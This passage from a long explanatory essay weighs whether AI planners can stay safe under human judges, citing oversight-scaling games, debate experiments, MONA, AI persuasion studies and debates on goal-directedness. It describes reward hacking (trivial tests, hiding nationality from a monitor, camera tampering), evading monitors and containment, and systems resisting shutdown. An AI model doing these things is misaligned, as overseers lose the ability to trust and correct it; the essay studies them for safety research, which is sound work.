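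Whether companies keep the safe design depends on what they give up by doing so. Drexler agrees that competition will push people to give AI control of fast decisions, such as guiding missiles or trading shares. But he argues that high-level strategy takes longer, and that quality matters more there than speed. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person can choose among them. The chosen strategy can include very fast responses, as American nuclear strategy, revised over decades, does.

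At the factory, choosing a plan takes the manager far less time than approving every purchase and schedule change. If she takes two weeks to choose a plan for a three-year project, she lengthens it by about 1%. Spending five minutes on each of 50,000 approvals would take her more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. The company would probably still have her choose the plan but automate the approvals.

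Ngo doubts that even the first decision would stay with people. If a chief executive can't improve on the AI's advice, and another AI carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The separate systems could then merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an unlimited goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than the other threats.

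In the discussion of his post, Ngo compared people who only check an AI's decisions to a board of directors, with the AI as chief executive. One reader replied that people have significant control over today's chief executives, at least compared with the control we imagine having over a superintelligence with a long-term goal. Boards do dismiss executives, though usually after they notice that something is wrong.

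No one has yet shown that a workable design exists. The record of human organizations is evidence that the arrangement can work when people fill the roles. But *The Resource Frame* doesn't test it with systems far more capable than the people choosing among the plans, and it leaves out the detailed architectures that such a test would need.

### Systems selected to please

Drexler doesn't present the scheme as complete. *The Resource Frame* says the scheme handles some kinds of failure, makes others less severe and leaves some unaddressed. The subjects it leaves for discussion elsewhere include how the design would deal with particular failures, and what would happen if developers optimized for human satisfaction on a very large scale.

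The second subject is close to his own main worry. He compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, because developers keep the systems that people find useful and agreeable. He expects this to produce systems that are very good at giving people what they appear to want, with possibly catastrophic effects on people's judgement, abilities and values. Social media feeds are his example of the early stages. In his 2019 report, Drexler had already described XiaoIce, a chatbot trained partly to form supportive emotional relationships and keep conversations going as long as possible, and wrote that it did this very well.

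In this scenario, selecting strongly for an imperfect score causes harm even if no system has a goal of its own. This is very close to the argument Drexler is answering. In 2019 he also granted that an economy as a whole tends to gather resources and improve its technology even if no single agent plans it. He called these tendencies *tropisms*, after the way plants grow towards light, and warned against mistaking them for a will. He therefore disagrees with the plan version less than it first appears. He accepts that optimization can do great harm without an agent, but he expects the harm to come mostly from giving people what they seem to want, and much less from plans to seize power.

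Drexler's own scheme also has trouble handling this threat, because it relies on people to choose well among the plans. An adviser that ignores whether anyone will take its advice has no reason to flatter, but he concedes that competition may favour advisers that flatter. If the manager tries two planning services and renews the one that makes her feel more confident, she may drop the one that was more honest about the risks. Spending limits on the third system wouldn't prevent that, and critics would help only if she were willing to pay for unwelcome news.

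## Can those who judge the plans keep up with the search?

Suppose the factory company collects 100,000 proposals, and 10 of them are harmful. Three reviewers read every proposal, and any one of them can reject it. Each reviewer misses 10% of the harmful ones. If they make their mistakes independently, the expected number of harmful proposals that get through is

10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

If all three miss the same proposals, it is

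10 × 0.1 = 1.

In the second case, the second and third reviewers add nothing, and the company can't tell, because it sees three approvals either way. A partial overlap also greatly weakens the review, as in the earlier example of five critics with one shared blind spot.

The overlap is a realistic worry because people can't do most of the reading. At ten minutes per proposal, one person would need more than eight years of full-time work to read 100,000. Most of the reviewers will therefore be language models, and even models from different companies have learned from much of the same text. If that text rarely mentions that a certain kind of contract causes trouble, the reviewers may all miss the problem. The proposer may have the same gap and so write such contracts without hiding anything.

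### Guards and Houdinis

Expecting a reviewer to catch 90% of harmful plans may also be too optimistic if the proposer is far more capable. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how a reviewer's chances of success change with the difference in ability. (*Scalable oversight* is the search for ways people or weaker systems can supervise stronger ones.) They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" oversees and a "Houdini" tries to get past it.

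In Mafia, villagers have to identify the player who is secretly working against them. In Debate, a judge chooses between two models that argue for opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, an inspector looks for hidden faults in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to contain an AI at a fictional company, while a third model narrates what happens.

The researchers rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. If the Houdini's rating in a game is d points higher than the Guard's,

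chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

A Guard rated 400 points lower than its opponent has a 1 in 11 chance of winning, or about 9%. The researchers then fitted curves relating these ratings to each model's general ability, measured by people's votes between chatbots. They used the curves to estimate how well people could oversee a system 400 points above the model they trust.

They allowed for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with an 80% chance each succeed together only 64% of the time. Even with the best number of steps, the estimates were low:

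| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who flips a coin would be right half the time.

The fitted curves also show that extra general ability helped the Guards more than the Houdinis in every game except Backdoor Code. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has asked why a planning system should be able to extend what it has learned to plans beyond anything in its training while the systems that supervise it can't. In three of the games, the supervisors would keep up if they were as capable as the systems they supervised. But people wanted weaker supervisors because they had more reason to trust them, and a supervisor as capable as the planning system needs supervision too.

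The intermediate steps are meant to address that problem, but the calculation assumes they are independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another, which could reduce errors or make them worse. If each model in the chain inherits a blind spot from the one that supervised it, the extra steps will be like the extra reviewers in the second case above.

The Houdinis in these games were instructed to oppose the Guards. A model that drafts factory plans without trying to deceive anyone should be easier to judge. How much easier depends on how hard the company selects for approval, because selection can fool a test without any intent to deceive, as it did when Ofria's mutants passed his.

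### A critic whose claims the judge can check

In Drexler's scheme, critics help the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether this works, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer argued for its answer unopposed. In the debate condition, the same strong model also played a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer.

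Each judge's score is its macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies right answers and wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with simpler instructions) |
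| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) |

When critics helped, they mainly stopped judges from approving wrong answers, reducing the rate of such approvals by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic was the same model as the proposer and still caught many of its mistakes, which is mildly encouraging about using critics that share the proposer's training. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and longer arguments added nothing measurable.

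Elasky and colleagues think a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats its objection as something to verify. In the two pairings that showed no gain, the critic was about as good as the judge, and after receiving a critique the judge checked answers much less often and tended to summarize the disagreement instead. They call this explanation a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

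The second condition is easy to meet in programming. A critic can name an input on which the program fails, and the judge can work through it. A manager can check some objections to a factory plan in the same way. If the objection is that clause 14 lets a supplier keep the deposit after a cancellation, she can read the clause. But she has nothing to look up if the objection is that the town will turn against the factory within eight years, so she has to decide how far to trust the critic. Elasky and colleagues tested only tasks whose answers a program could confirm, and they leave open whether critics help elsewhere.

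### Rewarding foresight instead of results

The company can also use a judge while it is training the planner. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method from Google DeepMind that limits what a model can learn to plan. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, each step gets credit for everything that follows it. MONA cuts off that credit and puts an overseer's forecast in its place:

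ordinary training: reward for this step + all later rewards

MONA: reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step

The approval is an estimate of how much the step will help later on, and the overseer gives it without seeing what happened.

Suppose the company trains its planner on real projects. In one, the planner adds contracts that make cancellation ruinous, so the manager can't cancel and the factory gets finished. Ordinary training rewards the contracts because they led to a finished factory. With MONA, they earn approval only if she looks at them and expects them to be good for the project. The planner can still look ahead, but it learns to do so only in ways that make sense to her.

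Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three small settings, with the same feedback for both.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write correct but very easy tests, so its measured score rose even though its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. Training with MONA produced a lower measured score but better code.

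In the second, the model had to summarize loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then make decisions from the summaries. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while finances did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the decisions still depended on nationality, though the monitor flagged almost nothing. After training with MONA, they didn't, and they were about as accurate as decisions can be without using nationality.

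The third was a simple grid game in which an agent could collect a reward twice by interfering with a camera. Agents trained to optimize further ahead did this more often, and the MONA agent never did it.

The overseer did not have to notice the bad behaviour in any of these settings, which is MONA's main attraction for anyone who doubts that reviewers can spot harmful plans.

MONA will also almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary training, and some of what it gives up may be valuable. In a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that a MONA system would struggle to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it. It would also struggle to find a cancer treatment that looks like a mistake to every expert. MONA can still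 exceed human ability to some extent, since people can often recognize a good plan that they couldn't have produced. The researchers don't recommend the method for today's systems.

The overseer also has to judge plans without seeing how they turn out. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the outcome of another model's decision, the decisions came to depend on nationality again. So the overseer must rely on forecasts, and the more she lets results guide her approval, the less MONA protects her.

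MONA doesn't help with harm that fits into one step. The company's 1,000 drafts are complete plans, so each is a single step. To benefit from MONA, the company would have to train its planner to propose a project in pieces small enough for the manager to evaluate.

### Aiming at the judge's rating

MONA's designers point out that the system still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its current step. Alex Turner, who led the early work on power-seeking theorems, objects more generally to systems that aim for a high rating from a judge. In his example, people want an agent to make diamonds. They train a judge to estimate how many diamonds each plan will produce, and they build the agent to get the highest estimate it can. Turner argues that this agent is aligned with the judge's estimates rather than with making diamonds, so it would choose a plan that makes no diamonds if the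 judge gave that plan a higher estimate.

Suppose the best factory plans are truly worth 10, and a judge rates every plan correctly except for one in a million, which it rates at 1,000. A planner that aims for the highest rating will look for those exceptions, while one that aims for the best factory has no use for them. If the company improves the judge until it misrates only one plan in a billion, the first planner has to search harder, but it will keep working against the judge as long as there are any errors left to find.

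The company's script is a milder case. It doesn't look for mistakes, but it keeps whichever draft scores highest, and 100,000 random drafts have about a 10% chance of including one of the one-in-a-million exceptions. Turner argues that a capable planner that aims for a high rating can find one with far fewer drafts.

One reply is that a system with no good examples to copy and no way to practise, such as a planner for the first factory of its kind, has to choose its plans by some evaluation. On this view the real danger is optimizing an imperfect rating too far, which is a matter of degree. Programs that play Go can optimize very hard without this danger because the rules determine who has won.

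Defenders of Turner's position can answer that using an evaluation is different from aiming at it. Someone who wants to make a million dollars uses their own judgement to compare business plans. They don't look for the plan that would best convince them they had already made the money, though they could probably think of one. Turner would like an AI to behave the same way, but that requires training it to care about the factory itself, and nobody knows how to do this reliably. In the meantime, his argument gives the company a reason not to train its drafting model on the manager's approval, even if the company still uses her approval to choose among the drafts.

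### Winning by persuasion

A plan can get a higher rating than it deserves because it is persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The figures below show how much more human persuaders changed these ratings than a chat about something neutral did.

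| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

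The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell accurate claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had made things up.

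A manager who reads a 60-page plan full of figures is in a similar position, and her approval may depend partly on the number of figures. She has advantages that these participants lacked, such as expertise, time and money at stake. The participants were also forming opinions about politics, and the AI had instructions to persuade them. But a propose-and-select loop can favor persuasive plans without anyone intending it. *Artificial Influence* (2023) lists, among the ways AI could out-persuade people, its ability to write many responses and pick the most persuasive, like a politician with a team of speechwriters. A loop that keeps the drafts managers approve of does the same thing.

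Among people whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is less reassuring when a manager is judging a plan for a factory, because she approves it only once and the builders may have started by the time she has second thoughts.

The results suggest an easy precaution, which is to limit the length of a proposer's argument for its plan. The plan itself would have to be exempt, or the manager would lose details she needs.

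### 722 manuscripts

Persuasive writing does not help an argument pass a judge that checks only its logic. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Many have a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. OpenAI said that some of the results without one could contain issues.

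OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722 (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that a sign error had ruined an argument in one of the three and affected the other two, and that the company revised 14 more manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version.

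Without a checker, even experts take time to find out whether a proof works. In February, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that the correctness of such work is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that the company came to regard at least five attempts as probably correct, but that one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

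A checker reduces how much people have to read. In September OpenAI published a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid motion. According to Mint, the model took about 88 hours to find it, and translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17. Mathematicians were still trying to follow the proof weeks later. To rely on the Lean check, they only have to make sure that the statement at the top means what they think it means, and the statement can be very short even if the proof runs to hundreds of pages. As with AlphaEvolve's Kakeya sets, the strength of the search is then no longer a problem for correctness.

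People can still get the short part wrong. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't match the written paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

The checker also tests only logic, so a proof can pass in Lean and still teach its readers nothing. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and would have rejected it as a journal editor.

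### Why a factory has no proof checker

An exact checker needs a precise statement of what people want and rules for deciding, from the text alone, whether the text delivers it. A proof meets both conditions because everything that makes it right is on the page. The quality of a factory plan also depends on what suppliers and officials do later and on what happens to the river. The company could write "the river stays clean" in formal language, but a program could confirm it only by relying on a model of the river, so the answer would be no better than the model. Dalrymple's proposal for formally checked designs faces this difficulty.

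A program can check some parts of the plan exactly. It can confirm that the budget adds up, that the schedule never requires the same crane in two places at once, and that no payment goes to a company outside an approved list. These checks are useful because persuasive wording doesn't affect them, and because they leave reviewers more time for the rest of the plan. A search that has to satisfy these checks will return plans that pass them, so any harm will be in the parts the checks don't cover.

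A drug programme looks more hopeful, since the company can test the drug on patients. But a trial is a much weaker check than a proof. If a drug has a fatal side effect in 1 patient in 10,000, and the trial gives it to 3,000 people, the chance of seeing even one case is

1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26%.

A trial also takes years and exposes people to the drug, so the company can't run one for each of 100,000 candidates. Someone has to choose the few to trial, using forecasts from computer models, laboratory tests and experts. If the experts check the candidates with the same models the search used to find them, they are likely to miss the side effects those models miss.

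## Can a system excel at bounded problems without becoming good at acting in the world?

Even a careful judge may fail if the planner has learned to get around judges. According to the searcher version of the argument, a system trained to solve very hard problems will probably learn to do this as a side effect, because the general methods that solve those problems also work on people. A company that wanted only good proofs, or only good factory plans, would end up with a system that was good at many other things too.

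### Red cars and blue cars

In his 2021 debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky used cars to distinguish a system that refuses to do something from one that can't do it. A company's engineers could at least try to train a system that can drive blue cars but refuses to. But he didn't expect training to produce a system that drives red cars very well and can't drive blue ones.

He worried that the system would have the skill to find a blue car if anything in its workings ever directed it to find one. He didn't predict that it would go looking, since it could do its job for years without a blue car.

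How much this proves depends on whether proving theorems is as similar to taking over the world as driving one car is to driving another. Yudkowsky also warned that people who don't know what two skills have in common will predictably overestimate how easy they are to separate. Ngo answered that people who don't know how abilities work also make the opposite error, because they tend to lump abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears might assume that anything able to see must also be able to hear.

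Ngo thought an AI could go far beyond people at mathematics without having goals about the real world. He argued that humans want to take over the world mainly because it resembles things their ancestors evolved to do, such as taking over a tribe. Evolution did very little to prepare them for science. Developers can train an AI on science directly, so it might become excellent at science while it is still poor at seizing power.

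Ngo also thought that a system would lack some of the skills an agent needs unless somebody trained it in them. A system that had only run experiments lasting hours or days might forget what it was doing after a week. Yudkowsky replied that one language model had trained on stretches of roughly 380 tokens (pieces of words) and then coped with about 4,000. This tenfold increase didn't surprise Ngo. Developers have since narrowed this gap in skills, partly by training models to keep their reasoning across long tasks.

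In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, written later that month, Ngo observed that AI had met several grand challenges with far less generality than people expected. Chess, for example, once seemed the height of human reasoning, but the algorithm that mastered it is nearly useless for anything else. In a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he said that a system can get by on memorized rules of thumb in a narrow domain, but that long tasks, varied settings and scarce data each demand something that gets "more out of less". Planning a factory involves all three, so by Ngo's account a system that only memorizes is unlikely to do it well.

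Yudkowsky conceded that theorem proving might be an exception. He imagined aliens offering a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. He thought people would then have a plausible, though not certain, way to save the world, by building a prover that relies on memorized patterns and deep search. The prover would learn the patterns by practising against itself, and an outer program like the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess and Go, would direct the search.

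But he said he knew of no theorem whose proof would save the world. Science seemed to him much harder to do safely, because people have to understand and judge a scientific answer, and the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world. It may also have to design experiments, which is already planning, because it has to search for a set-up whose results will distinguish between hypotheses. He placed a system that only analysed other people's data, such as particle collider records, somewhere between mathematics and active science.

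### From a grandmaster to the galaxy

In the discussion of *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Ngo took the claim that searching for a plan to cure cancer will lead people to build a dangerous agent, and listed versions of it with other tasks in place of curing cancer.

| Task | Does the claim hold, in Ngo's view? |
|---|---|
| Win a chess game against a grandmaster | Clearly not |
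| Write a poem as good as Shakespeare's | Very likely not |
| Solve the Riemann hypothesis | Probably not |
| Found a billion-dollar company | Open |
| Cure cancer | Open |
| Found a ten-trillion-dollar company | Open |
| Take over the USA | Open |
| Solve the alignment problem | Open |
| Take over the galaxy | Yes, for the sake of argument |

The argument is worded the same way in every row, so where it starts to apply must depend on some property of the tasks. Ngo asked what that property was.

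One commenter answered that a task becomes dangerous when it is both difficult and entangled with the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is difficult but isolated, while founding a company is difficult and entangled. Ngo found this sensible but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. The commenter admitted that nobody knows the threshold but suggested that building a product and beating established competitors would be above it. A program might earn a billion dollars by trading shares without understanding much else, but one that beats competitors has to outwit people, and it could then easily realize that it could outwit its makers.

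Another commenter pointed out that chess is safe only because programmers can describe every possible move and confine the search to those moves. If someone told a very capable general AI to become the best chess player in the world, it might gather resources and get rid of its opponents. Ngo agreed, but he was asking how agentic the *first* system able to do each task would be. He said the example was little evidence about that, because a highly capable agent will probably misbehave on almost any task.

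Ngo's hope rested on comparative advantage. Human intelligence is general, but it is better suited to building civilizations than to mathematics, so people took over the world before they could solve the Riemann hypothesis. An AI might have the opposite strengths and solve the hypothesis before it could take over the world. Ngo accepted that this difference stops helping once a system is so capable that it can take over easily, even though that isn't its strength.

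Whether a system can do useful science before it can seize power depends on how much better it is at science and how hard the useful tasks are. Suppose, for illustration, that a system always has twice as much skill at science as at seizing power, and that seizing power takes 100 points of skill. If curing cancer takes 150 points of skill at science, the first system to manage it has only 75 points for seizing power. If curing cancer takes 250 points, the first system to manage it has 125, which is enough to seize power despite its comparative disadvantage. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about both the size of the gap between the two skills and the difficulty of the useful tasks.

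### Does finishing a long project require wanting something?

Nate Soares argued that the two kinds of skill are linked in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). Some people had observed that language models didn't seem to want much, and asked when those who had predicted goal-seeking agents would change their minds. Soares replied that the models of the time were also bad at long projects, such as novel large-scale engineering, and that this was more or less the same fact as their not seeming to want much.

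He defined wanting by behaviour, so that a system wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever goes on inside it. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

Long projects in the real world keep running into surprises, and a system that changes its target after a surprise will seldom finish. If one surprise in 20 made it drop its target, its chance of keeping the same target through 50 surprises would be

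0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%.

Training for long projects is therefore likely to favour systems that keep returning to a target. Soares also claimed, with what he said was even less argument, that this target needn't be the one the developers intended. For example, evolution selected people for having descendants, but people invented birth control. A system that had become very good at removing obstacles might then treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

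Paul Christiano replied in the discussion that he thought Soares had overstated the connection. A system may be good at answering "Which action would maximize X?" without wanting X in the sense that matters for AI risk. One way to test whether it wants X is to ask it which action would maximize Y instead.

| | Asked for X | Asked for Y | Told to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| System that follows the request | Works around obstacles to X | Works around obstacles to Y | Stops |
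| System with a fixed target Z | Pursues X as far as that serves Z | Pursues Y as far as that serves Z | Resists, if stopping would prevent Z and it can |

While someone is asking for X, both systems may look the same and want X by Soares's definition. Christiano objected to using that definition in an argument that depends on the second row. If a system's prompt determines what it wants, people can change what it wants by changing the prompt.

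One defender of Soares accepted much of this, writing that a system that wanted only what its prompt specified would be very safe. But the defender added that such a system would still want things, and that how far people can see and control those wants is a separate matter. This reading makes Soares's first claim more plausible and much less alarming, since almost all the danger then comes from his second claim, about targets nobody chose.

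The persistence may come from outside the model. Another commenter suggested that a language model might contain nothing worrying by itself, but could form a very persistent system when combined with a program that keeps prompting it for the next step. In the factory, this program puts the company's request at the top of the history before every action, so the third system returns to its target after each late delivery. An engineer can remove that target by deleting the request from the prompt, but nobody knows how to remove a target that training has spread across a network's weights.

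A little evidence supports the first claim. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports preliminary results on short tests of abilities such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on a simple adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. But better models tend to do better on most tests, which raises the correlation between almost any two tests. The result also doesn't bear on the second claim, since a model can adapt well while pursuing the goal it was given.

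### Look-ahead in a chess network

If the searcher version is right, training will produce general procedures such as planning ahead, not just a large stock of rules of thumb. Games are a good test of this because researchers know what planning in a game would involve.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine. The engine normally uses a hand-written search to explore many lines of play. The researchers left out the search and examined only the neural network, which takes in a position and scores the legal moves in a single pass. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't.

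In one puzzle, White gives up a knight, Black takes it, and White checkmates with a rook. The network keeps separate information for each square, so the researchers could replace the information for one square with that from a slightly altered position. Across the puzzles, they did this for the square where the winning side's *second* move would land. At one layer, the average effect was equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Replacing the information for most other squares had a much smaller effect.

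They also found a single connection that often carries information from that later square back to the square of the first move. Cutting it seriously hurt the network's performance in more than a tenth of the puzzles, equivalent to a drop from 50% to 18% or lower. A simple classifier could identify the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy.

This first result covered only one line of play, in positions chosen because they were tactical. Cruz (2025) extended it in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, finding that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and some evidence that it considers several alternative lines. How much it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

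The network's training makes the result more relevant to pipelines. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that developers train the network on games the full engine plays against itself, and that it learns to predict how often the engine's search visited each move. The network therefore learned to look ahead while imitating the results of a search outside it. If the factory company trained its drafting model on past winners, it would be doing something similar, and part of the search could end up inside the model, as it did in Leela.

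But the same paper found that the look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. In 8,648 puzzles, the network ranked the right move first partway through its layers but not in the final layer. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate, and 87% of the solutions involve a sacrifice. The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but later layers shifted towards safe, quiet play. When the researchers steered the network away from safe play, it recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

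So a network can contain a planner and still not pursue victory consistently, which gives some support to Ngo's view that a system can have some of these abilities without others. It also suggests that the abilities may be hard to measure. Sandmann and colleagues note that a model may be capable of things that its outputs don't show.

### Plans for boxes and plans for words

Leela had an explicit search to copy, but *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found planning in a network that had no search to learn from. The network's task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can make the puzzle unsolvable with one bad push. The agent's designers gave it rewards but no model of the game or search procedure.

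The researchers trained simple classifiers to read from the agent's network, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed a route for each box. In one case, they showed the agent plan a short route, detect that it was blocked and build a longer one. When the researchers altered the plan inside the network, the agent followed the altered plan. The agent seems to search forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and it plays better with extra time to compute.

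Language models show weaker signs of this. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for saying that a model plans without writing the plan down. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word, and the same representation must also shape the words leading up to it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" must choose "an" over "a" because the next word will be "accountant".

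Of five sizes of the open model Qwen-3, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" when the coming word required it. Switching off the internal features for the planned word made it choose less accurately, and strengthening them helped smaller models that had failed. When writing rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early but seldom built the line towards it. In earlier research, by contrast, Claude 3.5 Haiku had chosen "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it" and then written a line that led there. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) compared three families of models and found that in all three, signs of such planning appear as models get larger, though their strength and location differ substantially.

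These experiments support the premise that training can produce internal search, but they give almost no support to the further premise that the search will work for goals nobody asked for. Much of Leela's look-ahead seems to be specific to chess. Jenner and colleagues counted 22 components that follow the moves of a knight, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, and none of these would help with a practical task such as a permit application. The Sokoban agent's plans consist of directions on an eight-by-eight grid.

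A planner inside a language model could have a far wider range, because it works with language. But the planning that researchers have found inside these models so far involves a word or a line of verse. This is only weak reassurance about current systems, because they do much of their planning in written reasoning.

### AlphaProof and GPT-6 Astra

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system described in *Nature* in 2025, comes close to the theorem prover that Yudkowsky conceded might work. A neural network generates possible proof steps, a search algorithm modelled on AlphaZero's explores them, and the Lean proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. The system learned by attempting millions of formal problems. It solved three of the five problems outside geometry from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved.

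AlphaProof produces only Lean code, and nothing in its training rewarded it for affecting people or computers. For competition mathematics, then, Ngo was right that a system can be highly skilled without being good at acting in the world. AlphaProof is only weak evidence that this holds for the harder tasks on his list, because Olympiad problems are much easier than the Riemann hypothesis, and a machine can check every proof but can't check a plan to cure cancer in the same way.

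GPT-6 Astra gives the opposite impression, since by OpenAI's own assessment it is extremely good at both mathematics and attacking computers. *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's September 2026 announcement, reports a score of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a set of very difficult mathematics problems. *Path to Astra*, from the same month, names Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the top of the company's scale for dangerous abilities.

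This doesn't refute Ngo, although it looks like a case of one skill bringing another with it. OpenAI trained Astra on far more than mathematics, and its training in coding and tool use is an obvious source of its skill at finding flaws in software. If a student studies both French and chemistry and does well in each, that doesn't show that learning French teaches chemistry. The cyber skill would support Yudkowsky's claim only if it appeared in a model trained on little besides mathematics. AlphaProof is much closer to that test than Astra is, and nobody has reported such a skill in it.

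Astra is better evidence about which systems companies build. A company can sell one general model to mathematicians, programmers and offices, and spread the cost of training it over all of them. The maker of a specialized prover has to compete with a model that a rival was going to train anyway. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that he was worried in large part about what current methods would produce first, and less about what is possible in principle. Astra is evidence for his view because, although the narrow system exists, so does a broad one that does very well at mathematics and also has the dangerous skill.

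OpenAI's remedy also fits the comparison with cars. The public version of Astra still has advanced cyber abilities, but OpenAI has trained or filtered it to refuse requests to use them. Its safety therefore depends on whether people can get around those refusals. AlphaProof doesn't need such refusals because it can't carry out cyber requests in the first place.

### Scientist AI

A prover is useful only to people who need proofs, but Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has proposed a system that would answer questions about everything and still have no goals. He and his colleagues call it *Scientist AI* and describe it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Later that year he founded the non-profit LawZero to develop it. The proposal responds to the leading companies' focus on general agents, which experiments suggest may deceive people or try to preserve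 themselves. Scientist AI would explain what it observes, without acting on the world or trying to please anyone.

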